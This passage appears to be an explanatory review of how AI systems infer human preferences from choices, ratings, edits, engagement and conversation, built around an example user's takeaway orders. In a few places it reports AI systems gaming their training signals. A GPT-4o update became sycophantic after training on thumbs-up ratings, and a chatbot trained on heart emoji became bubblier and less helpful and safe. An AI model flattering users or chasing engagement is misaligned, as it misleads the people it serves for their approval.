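The ratings determine only the differences between scores, so a reward model's score means little by itself. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for conversations that their chatbot handled badly. They first picked those with the lowest average scores, but longer conversations scored lower whatever their quality, so the selection contained four times too many role-playing and romantic chats. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes setting the level and scale of the scores by adding judgements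 of single answers against two fixed thresholds.

A standard reward model also has one reward function for everybody. If eight of ten raters prefer the shorter of two answers, the formula gives a reward difference of 1.39. It gives the same difference if one person prefers the shorter answer on eight occasions out of ten, so the model can't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person.

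*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates a separate reliability parameter, β, for each rater, from 1 for a perfect rater through 0 for one who answers at random to −1 for one who reliably picks the worse option. Because the raters judge the same items, the researchers can estimate their relative reliability from the data, but must fix the overall scale by convention. The method assumes that all raters share one underlying ranking, so a rater with unusual tastes could look inattentive.

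*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats disagreement as real. Its technique learns several reward functions from a varied group of raters and represents each person as a mixture of these functions. For a new person, it only has to learn the proportions of the mixture, which takes very few comparisons. An assistant could learn about Ruth this way without waiting for years of orders.

β can also vary from one rating to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate how likely it was that each choice reflected a known cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. The likelier the bias, the lower they set β and the less the rating counted. They tested this on questions with known answers, using simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer three times out of four.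 On the larger of their two sets of questions, the resulting model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the model before this training and about 1.7% for models trained with β fixed.

That is a large effect, but it depended on the judging model recognising the bias. For the four kinds of bias it could barely detect, the improvement was at most one percentage point. There is also no right answer to whether Ruth should prefer takeaway. If an assistant attributed every order on a tired evening to bias, it would discount most of her behaviour and conclude that she wants to cook. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules explicit feedback, and defend the method only for situations where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

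### Corrections, edits and tidy shoes

People reveal preferences in many ways besides ordering and rating. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the Boltzmann formula can handle most of them. To apply it, the analyst has to decide what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour.

| Evidence | What the person did | What they could have done instead |
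|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picked one of two options | Picked the other |
| Demonstration | Did the task one way | Done it any other way |
| Correction | Pushed the robot's arm aside | Pushed it differently |
| Switching off | Stopped the robot | Let it carry on |
| Instruction | Said "Avoid the rug" | Given another instruction |
| State of the room | Left the carpet untrodden | Left the room in another state |

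Switching a robot off, for example, is a choice between stopping it now and letting it finish what it was doing. The robot can infer that the person preferred it to stop, and that it should avoid similar plans in future. The last row needs no observed action. If a short cut crosses a carpet and the carpet is spotless, people have probably been walking round it. Shoes lined up by the door are also evidence, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

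The inference in every row depends on listing the available alternatives correctly. On an evening when Ruth's cooker was broken, takeaway was her only option. The formula then gives it a probability of 1 whatever she prefers, so the order is no evidence of her tastes. If her cooker was broken for three of her eight orders, leaving those out makes her record five to two, and β × *d* falls from 1.39 to 0.92. Skalse and Abate cite a finding by Rachel Freedman and colleagues that getting the alternatives wrong can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

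Editing a draft is the modern version of pushing a robot's arm aside. If Ruth rewrites an email her assistant wrote, the assistant can treat her version as preferred to its own. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to train language models on such edits, which people make anyway as they work. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that handles edits without a numerical reward. A language model compares the two versions and writes down what changed, for instance that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" when asking a colleague about dates. Such a note has an advantage over a score because the user could read it and object.

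Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. Suppose the assistant asks Ruth whether she would rather cook or order in, and she says cook. If the assistant gives this answer the same β as an evening's order, it counts as one more evening of cooking. Her record becomes eight orders to three evenings of cooking, and with β at 1 the estimated difference falls from 1.39 to 0.98. If the answer's β is more than six times that of an order, the best estimate changes sign, and the assistant concludes that she prefers cooking.

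So the assistant's conclusion about what Ruth wants can depend on how much it trusts what she says relative to what she does, and it can't work that out from her orders or her answer. The calculation also assumes that a single ranking underlies both, which may be wrong if she is ambivalent.

### Learning from users' reactions

Users of a popular chatbot produce far more behavioural data than any company could pay raters for. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Users add a heart to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers treated a reply without a heart as a negative example, although many people must like replies without marking them.

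Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at .95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues then used the model to train the chatbot, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, but it had a bubblier tone and scored lower on helpfulness and safety. People often send a heart as they end a conversation, and too much training on hearts led the chatbot to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

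OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and withdrew the update. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* suggests that this and other changes together may have made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

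Nie and colleagues also built models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They decided against training their chatbot directly on these predictions. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model trained to get a thumbs-up would learn to flatter. Users also tended not to give one when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, even if the question led to a better answer later. The team used the predictions only to help select training examples, and relied mainly on the annotators' rankings.

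The rankings also caused a problem. In tests of the twelfth version, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. But when users tried the new version, the number who engaged hardly changed, and those who engaged used it 2.9% less. The training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly but had too little data to score accurately. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

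Better data might have prevented that failure, because the reward model mispredicted which replies people would like. The model trained on hearts already predicted correctly which replies would get hearts, and better data would have made it even better at getting them.

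## Why does behaviour not settle what a person wants?

Even if Ruth's assistant could predict exactly what she would do on any evening, in any circumstances, it could not tell from her behaviour alone whether she wants takeaway. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves more generally that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour without assumptions about how people choose.

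### Many explanations for ten evenings

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which represents what she is trying to achieve, and a planner, which turns that aim into actions. The planner includes all her skills, habits and biases. Her behaviour depends on both, so inferring them from behaviour alone is like trying to work out two numbers when you know only that they add up to ten.

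We can always imagine a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person's reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs of planner and reward function. The table gives the Boltzmann model's usual explanation of Ruth's ten evenings, then applies the three pairs to the same evenings.

| Explanation | What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
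|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model | Takeaway, by 1.39 | Usually picks what she prefers (β = 1) |
| Perfect planner | To order on exactly those eight evenings and cook on the other two | Always picks what she wants |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing in particular | Orders on eight evenings in ten regardless |
| Contrary planner | Cooking, by 1.39 | Usually picks what she does not want (β = −1) |

The contrary planner is the case of a negative β, which most researchers rule out by assumption but which fits her record just as well. (Armstrong and Mindermann's own contrary planner is stricter and always picks the worst option.)

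A more plausible bias than contrariness can have the same effect. Suppose that tiredness and a one-tap order button push Ruth towards takeaway by an amount *b*, whatever she prefers. With β at 1, we can infer only from her record that *d* + *b* = 1.39, where *d* is her preference for takeaway over cooking. If *b* is 0, she prefers takeaway by 1.39. If *b* is 2.39, she prefers cooking by 1 but still orders takeaway on most evenings because of the push.

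Observing ten thousand evenings would give a more precise estimate of the total, but would not show how to divide it. New situations can clear up some other ambiguities. For instance, an assistant that doesn't know whether Ruth cares about price can watch what she does when prices change. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. If Ruth deletes the delivery app and starts cooking more, the app may have been pushing her to order, or she may have valued its convenience and lost a good reason to order.

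The assistant could make a serious mistake. Whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. One might hope it would eliminate the absurd explanations of Ruth's behaviour and leave the sensible one.

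Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit Ruth's behaviour can be used to compute it, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The indifferent planner comes very close to this limit because its program is the one for her behaviour plus a few characters that set every reward to zero. The perfect planner's program is only slightly longer.

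A realistic explanation needs much more information, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include such details. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations.

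This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. Armstrong and Mindermann support their conjecture that realistic explanations are longer with informal arguments. Even without that conjecture, simplicity gives little reason to prefer a sensible explanation to its opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns one into the other and adds almost nothing to the program.

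### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that people seldom work steadily against their own aims, which suggests that Ruth wants takeaway. Another might be that a choice made when exhausted is weaker evidence than one made after a rest, in which case she may still want to cook.

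The word "normative" refers to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be the case. Calling one of Ruth's evenings a lapse is a judgement about how well she chose, and her order history contains no such judgement.

People disagree about some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An assistant's designers would have to decide whose assumptions it should use.

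Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens could beat. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have four tens. Or she may be in love with him and want him to win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has them. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human brain, someone would first have to find out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

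Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough for researchers to infer the rest from data.

### How accurate the assumptions must be

Every practical method assumes something about how people choose. Skalse and Abate calculated how much ambiguity remains when that assumption is exactly right and the data are unlimited. If people always choose perfectly, their behaviour reveals the best course of action but usually not how the other options rank. An assistant that sees Ruth order green curry every time can't tell whether she would rather have pizza or an omelette when the Thai restaurant is closed. If people instead choose worse options less often, as the Boltzmann model assumes, their behaviour reveals the whole ranking.

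However, the inferred rewards may mislead in a new environment. Suppose that 90% of deliveries in Ruth's city arrive hot, and that she values cooking at 7. If she values a hot delivery at 10 and a cold one at 0, an order is worth 9 on average. If she values a hot delivery at 0 and a cold one at 90, an order is also worth 9, so both reward functions predict that she will order takeaway. Then she moves to a village where only half the deliveries arrive hot. An order is now worth 5 under the first reward function, so she should cook, but 45 under the second, so she should order. Inferring rewards was supposed to be better than copying behaviour because rewards would carry over to new environments, but Skalse and Abate show that behaviour in one environment cannot guarantee this.

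Some errors in the model do little harm. With unlimited data, a wrong value of β doesn't change the ranking as long as the true and assumed values are both positive. With only a few orders, β matters more, as Ghosal and colleagues' simulations showed. If the assistant only needs to find the best option, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who picks that option more often than any other, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. Under this modest assumption, Ruth's eight orders would mean that she prefers takeaway, but the assumption fails if tiredness outweighs her preference on most evenings.

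A small error in the discount rate, the factor by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step a person has to wait, can also have serious consequences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines such errors. Suppose Ruth can make a stew on Sunday to eat on Monday, and that doing neither is worth 0. If cooking is worth −1 to her, the meal is worth 2 and her discount rate is 0.9 a day, the plan is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. If she instead enjoyed the cooking by 89 and disliked the meal by 98, the plan would be worth 89 − 0.9 × 98, which is also 0.8. An assistant that assumes a rate of 0.9 cannot distinguish these cases by whether she cooks. At a rate of 0.91, though, the plan is worth 0.82 in the first case and −0.18 in the second, so she should make the stew in the first case but not in the second.

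Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a difference of about 0.5 or more, at which the rankings are roughly unrelated. Small errors about the consequences of a person's actions can do the same.

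Small errors in measuring behaviour can be just as harmful. Someone who orders takeaway on 51% of evenings behaves almost exactly like someone who orders on 49%, but under the Boltzmann model they have opposite preferences. Considering only reward functions with large numbers doesn't help, because large rewards can cancel out over a course of action, as they nearly do in the stew example.

These are worst cases, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. Hardly anyone would assign a reward of 89 to cooking and −98 to the result. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions might restore some guarantees, but point out that the true reward function must not be among those excluded.

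Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a case in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inference, but to do it they have to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer recorded. They think this is unlikely to happen in practice. Under a condition that excludes such cases, they prove that

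average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / *c*) × error in the behavioural model

where *c* is a positive constant that is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between reward functions. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. Roughly, the condition requires that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it over another. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding must not make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments. Small errors in the model also led to only small errors in the reward, both in simulations and with data from real people.

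Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also criticise the squared error as a measure, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders.

Ruth's assistant also cannot tell from her behaviour how far its assumed model is from the way she really chooses, and the limit depends on that distance. If she were contrary and the assistant assumed a β of 1, its predictions would be perfect even though its model was badly wrong.

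The assumptions therefore need a separate test. One option is to give people a known goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but this assumes they choose in much the same way when pursuing their own goals.

Simulations suggest that such tests are worth the effort. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared a robot given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with one that always used the Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and some kinds of irrationality even made the reward easier to infer when modelled correctly. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far ahead to consider. The Boltzmann model could explain this choice only if the two rewards were worth nearly the same.

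### When more engagement means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies a specific planner model to people who scroll through posts or videos. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

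In their model, the platform aims only to benefit its users, but it can observe only how much they watch. Each user has two decision systems. System 1 is impulsive, and if a video appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account how long system 1 is likely to keep the user there.

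The model has four parameters. After each video, system 2 remains interested with probability *q*. While it is interested, each video is worth *v* on average. The time spent on a video would be worth *W* elsewhere. A video appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A visit has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1 / (1 − *q*) videos on average, and the user gains *v* − *W* from each. System 1 then holds the user for another *p* / (1 − *p*) videos on average, each of which costs *W* and brings no benefit. So

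videos watched = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows what happens when *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
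| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The platform records nine videos per visit whether the content is very moreish (hard to stop watching) or holds the user's interest longer, but the user gains nine times as much in the second case. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, viewing rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

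Moreish content can benefit the user, since a gripping video may also be a good one. Suppose *v* rises from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, with *q* still at 0.8. The user does best when *p* is about 0.55, watching about six videos per visit and gaining about 6.5. A platform that maximises viewing would raise *p* to about 0.9, where the user watches between 14 and 15 videos and gains nothing.

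Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises viewing is worse for the user than the best available content, it must be more moreish, or hold system 2's interest longer while offering less value per video, or both. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have been enough. When nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value, maximising viewing comes close to maximising benefit.

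Kleinberg and colleagues' model treats system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, which is itself a normative assumption. It seems reasonable for the crisps, but less obviously so for Ruth, whose thoughtful self might prefer the curry.

### What behaviour can establish, and what else helps

Behaviour is good evidence of what people will do next in similar circumstances, which is all a restaurant needs to decide how much rice to cook on Thursday. Behaviour also limits which combinations of planner and reward are possible, since every explanation of Ruth's record has to account for about eight orders in ten. To infer what she wants, an assistant also needs other evidence and some assumptions about what that evidence means.

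Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users how satisfied they are after a visit. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Platforms can also ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them to find out when more viewing is a good sign.

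Return visits also help show what a person wants, because system 2 decides whether to open the app. If visits get longer but fewer people come, the content may be keeping people there against their better judgement.

A platform can also insert a break, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. If many people leave at that point, system 1 was probably keeping them there. Ruth's assistant could similarly wait two minutes before confirming an order. If she often cancelled, that would suggest the one-tap button was pushing her to order rather than just making ordering easier. This assumes that the wait gives her time to think and does not simply annoy her, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot supply such assumptions. A delay that Ruth asked for herself would be more informative. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise argue that when more users choose to add breaks, this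 suggests the platform is increasing viewing at those users' expense.

Ruth has also said that she wants to cook more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this statement is just more behaviour, which a contrary planner could also produce. It narrows the possibilities only if we assume that people usually report their wishes honestly and with some accuracy. On that assumption, it is more likely that she prefers cooking and that something pushes her towards takeaway on weekday evenings, but the assistant can't infer from her remark how strong that push is.

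## How well do language models find unstated preferences in conversation?

Ruth's assistant can learn from talking to her as well as from her orders. Language models look for unstated preferences in conversation in three ways. They can ask questions, choosing the ones they would learn the most from. They can pick up on things a person says in passing, such as Ruth's complaint that she hates washing up. If they have a memory, they can also store what they infer and use it in later conversations.

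### Asking informative questions

A question is informative if the assistant can't predict the answer. Information theory measures this in bits. If the assistant thinks Ruth will say yes with probability *p*, her answer is worth on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether she would cook if the ingredients were already in the fridge. Asking her is then worth 1 bit. If it is 95% sure from her orders that she eats meat, asking about that is worth only 0.29 bits. Tiwari (2026), in *GUIDE*, describes a system that uses probabilities to choose its questions in this spirit. It made better investment recommendations early in a conversation than previous methods did, though only simulated investors tried it.

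A simpler approach is to tell a language model to ask good questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced this as generative active task elicitation in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph or labelled ready-made examples. Others answered yes-or-no or open questions from GPT-4, or judged examples it made up. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

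The model's predictions were better after a conversation than after a written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the researchers also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraph on all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish this for the question about stolen bread. Participants generally found the conversations no more tiring than writing. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in .edu. They had probably not thought of universities, and a single question would have been enough to remind them.

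People may convey even more by choosing. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which as few as two of a person's choices predicted their preferences as well as instructions they had written for an AI. Participants often misjudged which method worked better and picked the less accurate one. The best kind of question depends on how far the conversation has got. *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people looking for recommendations mostly favoured questions about general attributes at the start, but neither these nor questions about particular items worked best throughout.

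### Simulated users who already know what they want

Testing with real people is slow, so many researchers use a language model to play the user. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested four small or inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on three tasks. The models played the guessing game 20 Questions, gave advice to a user with one to three hidden preferences, and summarised a text for a user with two or three.

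GPT-4o played the user, who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. After each exchange, the assistant produced a guess, an answer or a summary, and a second copy of GPT-4o judged whether it fitted all the hidden information. The conversation ended at the first success, or after 20 turns in the guessing game and 10 in the other tasks. The averages below weight every model and topic equally and count a failed conversation as using all its turns.

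| Task | Average success | Lowest to highest | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, topic known | 82% | 62–95% | 9.3 |
| 20 Questions, topic unknown | 40% | 7–97% | 16.1 |
| Advice, one preference | 82% | 53–100% | 4.1 |
| Advice, three preferences | 62% | 17–93% | 6.2 |
| Summary, two preferences | 77% | 53–93% | 4.5 |
| Summary, three preferences | 70% | 44–93% | 5.2 |

The models' success varied widely by topic. With three hidden preferences, they succeeded at least 87% of the time on medical care but at most 50% on shopping. Some of the successes on easier topics may have been luck, since a sensible general answer can satisfy a preference the assistant never discovered.

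The order of questions also mattered. One simulated user who wanted restaurants in Mumbai avoided spicy food. GPT-4o mini discovered this preference when it asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, after cuisine and restaurant style. After the user said they liked Indian food, Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions, regional dishes and festivals before it asked about diet. The assistants also often discovered a preference but later neglected it or applied it only in part.

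The judge was another source of error. Three Claude models checked its work and rated it as following its instructions in only 74% of conversations. Tsaknakis and colleagues regard this as good enough because two other candidate judges did much worse, but small differences between the assistants are hard to trust with this much error.

The researchers wrote down every hidden preference as a sentence before the conversation began. The benchmark therefore tests whether an assistant can find unstated preferences, such as Ruth's hatred of coriander, but not tacit ones, which a person cannot put into words. The Mumbai user could say "I avoid eating spicy foods entirely" as soon as the assistant asked the right question. When the assistant asked about cuisine, on which the user had no written preference, GPT-4o made one up, as people sometimes do.

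*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) objects that real shoppers often cannot answer a question until they have learned something. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots has no view on how deep the tread should be. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater and let them request examples or an explanation before answering. Every participant did so for at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation.

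The researchers then built simulated shoppers with the same limitation. Each shopper had a target item, taken from a real person's history of purchases or ratings, but could not use a preference about a feature until the assistant had asked the right question, shown an example or explained the feature. After up to five turns, the assistant recommended five items and the shopper picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it knew all their preferences in advance, but only 27.6% when it had to find them in conversation. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books. The models asked many questions but almost never explained a technical feature.

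Saracay and colleagues describe this as helping users construct preferences, but the target item determines every answer before the conversation starts, so the assistant can only uncover a preference. In a related limitation, the human study counted any written preference as a success without checking whether different examples would have led the same person to a different preference.

### Talking through examples with real people

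*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system to which real people explained what they meant by a word that is hard to define. The system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, produces a personal reward model that judges behaviour by one person's standards. In the first study, 21 participants taught it what counts as respectful when a character gathers apples on a small grid it shares with three neighbours, each with an orchard.

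The system first sorts over 1,000 recordings of the character's behaviour into groups and picks a typical recording from each. The participant says whether the character acts respectfully in each one and why. A language model then guesses what the participant is paying attention to, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggests other things to consider, such as whether it picks up rubbish. The participant responds, and can explain the recordings again.

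Next, the system asks about the recording it is least certain about. Uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between the probabilities it gives "respectful" and "disrespectful", so probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and then labels new behaviour.

The second study asked nine people whether a self-driving car should swerve in dilemmas where someone would be harmed either way. In both studies, the researchers compared the system's accuracy with that of a language model that had the participant's explanations but not the reflective part of the dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on 30 labelled cases per person, either separately for each participant or on everyone's labels together.

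| Study | With reflection | Without reflection | Separate networks | Pooled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect (21 people) | 68% | 59% | 59% | 48% |
| Driving dilemmas (9 people) | 65% | 53% | 79% | 77% |

The accuracy figures for respect give both labels equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue did best on respect, with only four recordings per person. Participants disagreed a great deal about respect, and only one pair used the same set of considerations, which explains why pooling their labels was useless. They agreed more about the driving dilemmas, where both kinds of network easily beat the dialogue. A long conversation therefore seems most worthwhile when people's standards differ and labelled examples are scarce. Even then, 68% accuracy is too low for a system to act unsupervised on someone's idea of respect.

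### Hints and memories

Someone who never answers a direct question about her health may still reveal something about it while asking for a recipe. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) sets out rules for writing test conversations in which users hint at a preference without naming it. In one, a user asks for snacks that won't raise blood sugar much and mentions that her mother has nagged her about sugar since starting metformin, a diabetes drug. A perceptive reader would infer that diabetes runs on her mother's side of the family. The rules require that the inference be possible but take at least one step of reasoning.

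Language models seem fairly good at such inferences. ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated most of the inferences about them as accurate. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports that models used people's preferences more accurately when they had a structured list of them than when they had to search the original conversations.

But an accurate memory does not guarantee a better answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both answers in a pair, one with access to the person's stored memories and one without.

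| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the middle instruction, people tended to prefer GPT-5.2's and Claude's answers that used memory, but rejected Gemini's by 59.5% to 30.7%. The researchers chose questions where memory substantially changed the answer, so these figures do not describe everyday use.

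Automatic judges chose personalised answers much more often than users did. Among pairs where the user had a strong preference, users chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, a language model acting as judge chose it 67.2% of the time, and a standard reward model 81.1%. A company that relied on such judges could make its assistant more personalised in ways that users like less.

In a longer experiment, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) had 992 people spend five consecutive days talking to a chatbot about their relationships. Depending on the group, the chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, a summary of the participant's survey answers, or no information about the participant. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make the chatbot seem more useful or competent, or make them feel closer to it. All of these ratings rose over the five days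 in every group.

On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off by itself. An exploratory analysis also found that the number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory, although they did not report being more open. A memory may therefore help an assistant gather more information about someone without making its advice more useful to them.

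### Finding a preference or creating one

Several of the people who taught the apple-gathering system about respect told interviewers that their definition of it had changed along the way, partly because of the system's suggestions. The researchers first called this stage of the dialogue "preference clarification". Blair, Larson and Law's *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a later paper on the same two studies, calls it "preference construction".

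The accuracy figures cannot show whether the dialogue uncovered people's preferences or helped create them, because participants labelled the test cases afterwards. Suppose a man began to consider rubbish only after the system mentioned it. A model that had read their exchange would predict his later labels better, but it would be predicting a standard that the system had helped to create. The second study offers some evidence against this explanation, because the dialogue improved accuracy even though only one of the nine participants went back to revise earlier answers. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection also helps people communicate views they already hold.

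To check whether talking to GPT-4 had influenced people, Li and colleagues compared the proportion who said yes to each test question after the conversation with the proportion who said yes after writing a paragraph. They found no shift, which is evidence against GPT-4 strongly pushing people in one direction. But if it had made some people stricter about stolen bread and others more lenient, the changes could have cancelled out. Writing a paragraph can also shape a person's views, so the comparison group may have been influenced too.

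Other experiments show that the form of a question can change people's answers even when the goal stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle in a game with fixed rewards. One clip might earn more points while another showed better driving decisions. Changing only the question affected how people applied the rewards and moved their answers towards one standard or the other, though the effect was statistically significant only in some settings.

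People can also change their preferences when they compare the same answers again. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Some of those slight preferences may have existed only while the person was comparing the answers.

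To tell whether conversations discover preferences or construct them, a study would need evidence of what people chose before anyone asked them. It would then need to randomly assign them to conversations that give the same information in different words, and track their choices for some weeks. A control group should have no conversation, because questions can change people however they are worded.

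An assistant could offer people like Ruth a weekly plan, telling half of them that they would cook on three weekdays out of five and the other half that they would order in on two. If 70% of the first group accept and only 40% of the second, at least 30% of people would give a different answer depending on the wording. If the two groups still cook at different rates a month later, the wording has probably helped to create a lasting preference; if not, it probably affected only their answers. Equal acceptance rates would be less informative because opposite effects could cancel out, so the researchers would also need to ask the same people again with the other wording.

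None of these experiments combined all of those measurements. An assistant could still make a crude check by proposing the plan to Ruth again the following week in the other wording. If she said yes the first time and no the second, the assistant would have good reason not to store "wants a meal plan" in its memory.

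## What is motivational interviewing, and does it work?

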